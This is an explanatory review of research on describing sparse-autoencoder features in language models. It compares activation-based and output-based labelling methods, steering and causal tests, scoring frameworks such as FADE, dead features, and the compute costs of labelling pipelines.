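All of these tests rely on the assumption that a feature's effect stays much the same as the feature gets stronger. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, varied the strength and compared steering with one feature, several features at once, and random directions. They used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

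Their clearest case is a Gemma feature whose most activating texts are "as an AI" disclaimers. Without steering, 97% of the model's answers to introspective questions contained a disclaimer. When the researchers steered the model against the feature's vector, this fell to 61%, and the share of answers written as "we" rose from 6% to 100%. The steered text was as varied as normal text, so the model hadn't simply broken down. A reader of the feature's description would correctly expect fewer disclaimers, but not the switch to "we". Most answers still contained a disclaimer, so the researchers go too far when they treat the new voice as a replacement for the old one.

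A similar feature in Qwen contradicts its description more directly. Amplifying it should have produced more disclaimers, but the disclaimer rate fell from 88% to 34%, and the model began writing about contemplation and introspection. The text was also much worse, with only 12 of 96 answers reasonably varied and free of repeated phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual automatic check for broken text, which looks for very short outputs and repeated words, flagged none of the 96. Other steering experiments that rely on such checks may therefore have counted some broken text as a success.

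Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that a description based on activating texts can identify when a feature fires without identifying what it causes. They have one clean example and one partial one, and found no others in a search through 50 Qwen features. They attribute the lack of further examples to Qwen's text breaking down at the intervention strengths that change its style. They do not estimate how common the problem is.

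They also tested suppressing several features at once. When they suppressed any one of three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder, the model still wrote intact recipes and tyre-changing instructions. When they suppressed all three, 7 of 72 texts were recipes with meaningless codes in place of the content, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random pushes that disturbed the model's activations about as much. No description of a single feature would predict this. The evidence for a joint effect is weaker on Llama, because suppressing one feature hard enough did similar damage.

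### When the effect depends on context

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, asked whether a feature does the same thing each time it fires. For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active, removed it from each one and recorded how every token's logit changed. They then compared the lists of changes across contexts. If the feature always promotes the same tokens, the lists should be proportional to one another.

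The researchers expected a feature's role to affect whether it promotes similar tokens in every text. A feature for a fact, such as which country a city is in, might do so. A feature that helps the model copy an earlier word has to promote "apple" in one text and "car" in another. To find features of the second kind, the researchers looked for ones that were active almost throughout tasks such as copying a word, applying a made-up rule or translating. In one task, removing nine of these features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 94% on average.

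Yet their effects were almost never consistent. The researchers studied three types of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. Of 239 selected features, counting a feature once for each task it appeared in, only three pushed the logits in one consistent direction. Among features for facts, 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had a consistent direction. About 19% of the fact features showed a looser pattern, in which the changes were mostly mixtures of a few fixed components.

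Both output methods produce a single list of tokens per feature, which would reveal little about a feature that promotes "apple" in one text and "car" in another. Such a feature can still be described by its effect, for example as "helps to repeat a word from earlier in the text", but an explainer model is unlikely to arrive at that description from the list alone.

It is unclear how far this result extends. Layer 12 is in the middle of a 26-layer model, where Arad and colleagues also found few features with clear effects. Features in the last third of the layers may be more consistent. Hoang and colleagues also removed features instead of amplifying them. Clamping a feature to a high value could well have a more uniform effect, as it did when the model repeated "hair", even if the feature does different things in ordinary text.

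### Predicting effects from activations

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested the scores that researchers use to find features for a behaviour, rather than written descriptions of features. These scores rank features by how closely their activations are associated with the behaviour in ordinary text, so they depend on the same kind of evidence as MaxAct.

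Such evidence can mislead. Suppose two features always fire together and by the same amount, but later layers use only the second. In ordinary text, the first feature predicts the output perfectly, yet steering with it does nothing. More text won't help if the two features always fire together there too. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that observations can't determine the effect of pushing a model's activations in a direction in which they never vary across the observed texts, without further assumptions about how the model responds.

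A linear probe fits a straight line to activations and outputs in ordinary text. The alternative is to calculate a gradient, the rate at which the probability of an answer changes when the feature changes slightly. The researchers compared the two on GPT-2, Gemma-2 2B and 9B, and Llama-3.1-8B by removing single features and checking whether the answer became more or less likely. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, and the linear probe did so in 17% to 35%.

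The probe did worse than a coin toss because it reads only the last token of the prompt. Many features fire only on earlier tokens, so the probe often predicts no change, which the researchers count as wrong. Probes that read every position had less of this problem but still overestimated effects.

The gradient worked well for steering up to about the strongest activation the researchers had observed for a feature, but at five times that strength, its estimate was off by more than half for most features. Like the steering grids, this suggests that a feature's effects in ordinary text and under heavy steering may need separate descriptions.

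### What each kind of test can answer

These studies can produce different results for the same feature because they test different things. Swapping activations between prompts tests whether the model uses a feature to carry a particular piece of information. Because the feature's value stays within its normal range, this is the best of the three designs for learning about its ordinary role. But it requires a task with a known right answer, and a feature can fail the test because other features carry the same information.

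Steering tests what happens when someone turns a feature up or down, but the result depends on the steering strength, the prompt and who judges the text. Measuring logits requires no judge and can detect effects too small to change the generated text. But it covers only the next token, and a score that checks a fixed list of tokens will miss effects on tokens outside the list.

The three tests would probably give different results for the "primary" feature. Its output score is close to zero, because amplifying it doesn't make the model write "primary". Strong steering has an obvious effect, making the model repeat "school". Swapping the feature's activation between a sentence about a primary school and one about a secondary school might show that later layers rely on it to tell the two apart, or that they get the same information from elsewhere. A low score on one test is therefore weak evidence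 that a feature does nothing, and a description that passes one test could still fail the others.

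## What the findings mean for labelling pipelines

A pipeline that describes hundreds of thousands of features can't run several causal tests on each one. Its operators have to decide which evidence to show the explainer model, how to score the descriptions it writes and how much computing to use on each feature. The case for output descriptions affects all three decisions, though not always in the way Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest.

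### What the explainer model sees

The idea of showing the explainer model a feature's output tokens is older than their paper. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI released an open-source pipeline for labelling SAE features, an early version of the one that Paulo and colleagues later wrote up. The team normally gave the explainer model, Llama-3 70B, texts with the activating tokens marked. In one experiment they added other information, including the tokens that the feature's decoder vector promotes most, which is nearly the same list that VocabProj uses. The new descriptions didn't score significantly better. The team thought the explainer model was overthinking and picking up irrelevant details, which made its descriptions vague.

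This result is weak evidence against using output tokens, because both of EleutherAI's scores depend only on where a feature fires. In detection, a scorer model uses the description to pick out the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given texts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the feature fires on those tokens. A description can therefore score badly on both even if it correctly describes the feature's effect on outputs.

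For example, one of EleutherAI's own features, from the small open model Pythia, fires on function words and punctuation marks with no obvious connection. Llama-3 found no useful pattern in them. But the tokens the feature promotes most include "her", "she" and "herself", and from these Llama-3 identified a link to female pronouns. The team gives the true description as "this feature promotes gendered pronouns". To do well on detection with that description, a scorer would have to guess where Pythia was about to predict such a pronoun. The description "function words and punctuation" might well score higher, even though it is nearly useless for understanding the feature.

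Neuronpedia began giving output tokens to its explainer models in 2025. In May, it added them to its version of OpenAI's method, according to Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* page. In June, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced a method that gives the explainer model the text around each of the strongest activations, the token on which the feature peaked, the token after it, and the ten tokens that the feature promotes most. The model has to answer in as few words as possible.

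Lin's examples are transcoder features from Gemma-2 2B. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Neuronpedia's older method had described one of these features as a mix of locations, political words and code. The feature's top output tokens were all cities, and when given these tokens, the explainer model wrote "cities".

For another of Lin's features, the older method had produced "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the explainer model. The new method produced "say 8", because the token after the activating one was always "8". The tokens that the feature promotes most were no help, since they had nothing to do with 8. The new description is probably an improvement, but it describes an effect, and the evidence for it is a correlation in the input texts. The feature may promote "8" indirectly through later layers,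 or it may fire alongside other features that promote "8". Clamping the feature and checking whether "8" becomes more likely would help to settle this.

Neuronpedia ran the method on the last ten layers of Gemma-2 2B, where projections tend to be most reliable. Lin gives examples but no scores, and warns that short descriptions based on lists of tokens may miss patterns that span longer texts. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page describes the method as an attempt to replicate one that Anthropic had used in its research on attribution graphs, which trace how features influence each other and the output. The method is therefore not a sign that Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed practice, although Lin had supplied them with data.

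Neuronpedia uses output tokens to describe some features of newer models but not others. For many features of Gemma 3 27B, it uses a method that also shows the explainer model the top ten output tokens but gives it fewer instructions. One feature in layer 40 is described as "description", and the tokens the feature promotes include that word in several languages. For one layer-5 feature, however, the stored description on Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* page is the explainer model's unfinished reasoning, which runs to hundreds of words and never gives an answer. For many Llama features and some Gemma 3 ones, Neuronpedia uses a simpler method that leaves out the output tokens, as its *np_max-act* page shows.

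A label written without looking at output tokens can miss how a feature affects the output. For example, Neuronpedia gives a first-layer feature in Gemma-2 2B such a label, "explains". The tokens this feature promotes most are "what", "how" and "that", and the one it suppresses most is "explains". Like the "primary" feature, it seems to mark the current word, so someone who amplified it to get the word "explains" might get less of it. Only steering could confirm this for a feature in such an early layer.

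### What the scores reward

Developers who add output evidence to a pipeline but keep scoring descriptions on inputs have no good way to tell whether the new evidence helped. Input scores can still rise, as they did for Gemma-2's residual features in the steering experiment, but EleutherAI found no clear gain with other models and a different test.

Input scores also have problems unrelated to outputs. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer model and the wording of the descriptions. Together these choices affected scores more than the type of SAE did. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Average scores stayed fairly stable, but on most measures the ten highest-scoring features from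 one draw overlapped with the ten from another about as much as chance would predict. Someone who uses these scores to choose the most interpretable features may therefore be choosing largely at random.

Some fuzzing tests can be passed without using the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked at 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 GPT-2 features. In 91% of the activating examples, the feature's strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached an accuracy of 0.979, where guessing gives 0.5. Language models given the descriptions reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, but a rule that only counts marks did almost as well and depends less on the reconstruction. The language models rarely gave the same answer as the middle-token rule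 in the few cases where it was wrong, so their scores probably reflect the descriptions to some extent. To show how much, a pipeline would need to report the score for a shuffled description alongside the score for the real one.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, built a scoring framework that covers both inputs and outputs. It has four scores:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether texts written to fit the description activate the feature more than ordinary texts |
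| Responsiveness | Whether natural texts that contain the concept activate the feature more than texts that don't |
| Purity | Whether the feature's strong activations occur only on texts with the concept |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept |

Clarity resembles Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test, but it uses random natural text for comparison. Puri and colleagues chose this because they think that telling a model to avoid a topic biases what it writes.

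To measure faithfulness, they have the model continue 50 random texts by 30 tokens each while they multiply the feature's activation by factors between −50 and 50. For SAE features, which are usually inactive, they multiply the highest activation seen in the dataset. GPT-4o mini then judges which continuations contain the concept. The score is

Faithfulness = (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

where R₀ is the share of continuations with the concept when the feature is switched off, and R_max is the largest share at any factor. A negative result counts as zero. If the concept appears in 10% of texts with the feature off and in 37% at the best setting, the score is 0.27 / 0.9 = 0.3.

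They compared several kinds of description on 1,000 SAE features from layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B:

| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's MaxAct | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Puri and colleagues' MaxAct | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Ten most promoted words | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The list of ten words, essentially VocabProj without an explainer model, had the best faithfulness score. Of the two MaxAct versions, Puri and colleagues' did better on all three input scores but no better on faithfulness. In other experiments, showing the explainer model more texts or replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o also improved the input scores but not faithfulness. The same happened with Transluce's MaxAct++ on Llama's neurons.

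The size of the word list's lead is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, both MaxAct versions have a faithfulness of 0.17 instead of 0.21, with their other scores unchanged, and this difference is half the lead. Puri and colleagues measure faithfulness only where clarity and responsiveness are both at least 0.5. Each average therefore covers a different set of features, and a feature like the pronoun one, whose effect is easy to describe but whose inputs are not, would probably be excluded. They also don't check whether the steered text still makes sense. This could favour the word list, because pushing a feature to 50 times its highest activation may well make the model repeat the words on the list.

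Like the output methods, faithfulness doesn't separate promoted concepts from suppressed ones, because it uses whichever factor works best, including negative ones.

### What each method costs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues present their methods as low-compute alternatives to MaxAct. For all the MLP neurons of Gemma-2 2B, they estimate 3.9 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations for MaxAct, 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for VocabProj and 9.9 × 10¹³ for TokenChange. By these estimates, MaxAct needs about 140 times as much compute as VocabProj and about 400 times as much as TokenChange.

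The MaxAct estimate is based on 25,000 texts of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens, at about 12 billion operations per token. One pass through these texts records the activations of every neuron, so it takes the same amount of compute for one neuron as for all 239,616. The VocabProj estimate is also sound. A neuron's vector has 2,304 numbers and the vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a projection takes about 1.2 billion operations, and projecting every neuron takes 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations.

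The TokenChange estimate looks far too low. At 12 billion operations per token, 9.9 × 10¹³ operations are enough for about 8,000 tokens, or eight runs of the 32 prompts. But every neuron needs its own run, because clamping several at once would mix their effects. Running 1,024 tokens for each of 239,616 neurons means processing about 245 million tokens. That takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, 77 times as many as MaxAct. This calculation is not in the paper but follows from its settings. Skipping the layers before each neuron would save perhaps half of the work, which wouldn't change the conclusion.

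With these settings, TokenChange therefore takes less compute than MaxAct only for up to about 3,100 features. The comparison also depends on how much text MaxAct uses. Puri and colleagues collected activating examples from about 2.3 billion tokens, and a pass of that size would take around nine times as much compute as running TokenChange on every neuron. VocabProj takes little compute in either case, so it would make sense to run it on every feature and keep TokenChange for features that someone plans to steer with, such as those selected with Arad and colleagues' output score. TokenChange would be especially useful in early layers, where VocabProj is least reliable.

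These figures exclude the explainer model, which has to write a description whatever evidence it is given. At July 2024 prices, EleutherAI put the cost of writing the descriptions at $160 per million features with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Scoring effects with little compute is harder, because the model has to write new text for each feature. The output test needs up to 300 tokens of steered text per feature. Faithfulness needs about 10,500 tokens, which is why Puri and colleagues skip features with low input scores. Scoring a random sample of features could save just as much compute, and the average would then include features with poor input descriptions.

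### Dead features

MaxAct can't describe a feature that none of the chosen texts activate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29% of the features in some Gemma-2 SAEs are dead in this way. VocabProj and TokenChange can still describe them because neither needs a text that activates the feature.

The researchers used output descriptions to search for texts that would activate 1,850 features that had been inactive in Neuronpedia's data. For each feature, Gemini wrote 150 sentences from the descriptions. The researchers also assembled 1,450 sequences from the tokens that VocabProj and TokenChange listed. At least one prompt activated 62% of the residual features and 9.1% of the MLP features. The 62% may be too high, because the paper gives the number of activated residual features as 491, which would be only 53% if residual features made up half the sample.

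For one of these features, in layer 23, VocabProj's description was about gaming, players and game mechanics. A line about player agency and branching narratives activated the feature, and steering with it made the model write about games, so the description fitted both that input and the effect.

Most of the successes are less convincing. In 73% of them, the prompt was a single listed token right after the symbol that marks the start of a text. Few natural texts begin with any given word, so a dataset could easily miss such an activation. But the position itself may also have helped activate the feature, and the researchers don't report trying random tokens there for comparison. Sentences that Gemini wrote from the descriptions are a better test of the descriptions, but they activated only 70 features, or about 4% of the sample.

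Many features that seem dead may fire on more suitable text. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, and 15% of its features never fired. When they lengthened the texts from 256 tokens to 1,024, this fell to 5%. When they kept the texts at 256 tokens but used a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, it fell to 1%. The Neuronpedia sample in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' cost estimate has about a third as many tokens, in texts of 128 tokens each. If a pipeline finds many dead features, it is probably worth trying longer texts from a corpus closer to the training data before building special prompts.

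Activating a feature once also doesn't show that the model uses it. A feature that responds only to an isolated word at the start of a text may contribute nothing to ordinary predictions, even if clamping it has a clear effect. A description based only on outputs can still help someone steer with the feature, but it should come with a note that nobody has seen the feature fire on natural text.

### Publication and uptake

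Gur-Arieh and colleagues presented the work in Vienna in July 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Puri and colleagues published FADE in the conference's companion volume.

In November 2025, Feldhus and Kopf wrote in their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that frameworks combining several kinds of evaluation "are becoming the new standard", giving Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests and FADE as their two examples. The claim was premature, because their overview lists eleven studies that score descriptions by simulating activations and only three that use steering or other interventions. They also acknowledge that most automatic scores are still correlational, and they call for more causal tests and a shared benchmark.

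Several later papers use the work mainly as background. Chen cites it as one of several attempts to improve descriptions, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) cites it in its methods as a precedent for using GPT-4o mini as the explainer model. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) credits Gur-Arieh and colleagues with part of a shift towards output-based descriptions and extends the approach to images. It steers a feature inside a vision model and has a language model describe the result. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) combines the projection behind VocabProj with three others and uses interventions to test whether the predicted effects occur.

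No other team appears to have rerun the output test on the same kinds of features with the same methods. FADE comes closest, and its result is in the same direction, but its comparison covers a single layer and uses raw word lists instead of written descriptions. It also doesn't test TokenChange or the ensembles, which had some of the best scores in the original experiment. The original team doesn't appear to have published a follow-up that reduces the noise in the output test or separates promoted concepts from suppressed ones. The code and descriptions are public, so other researchers could do either.
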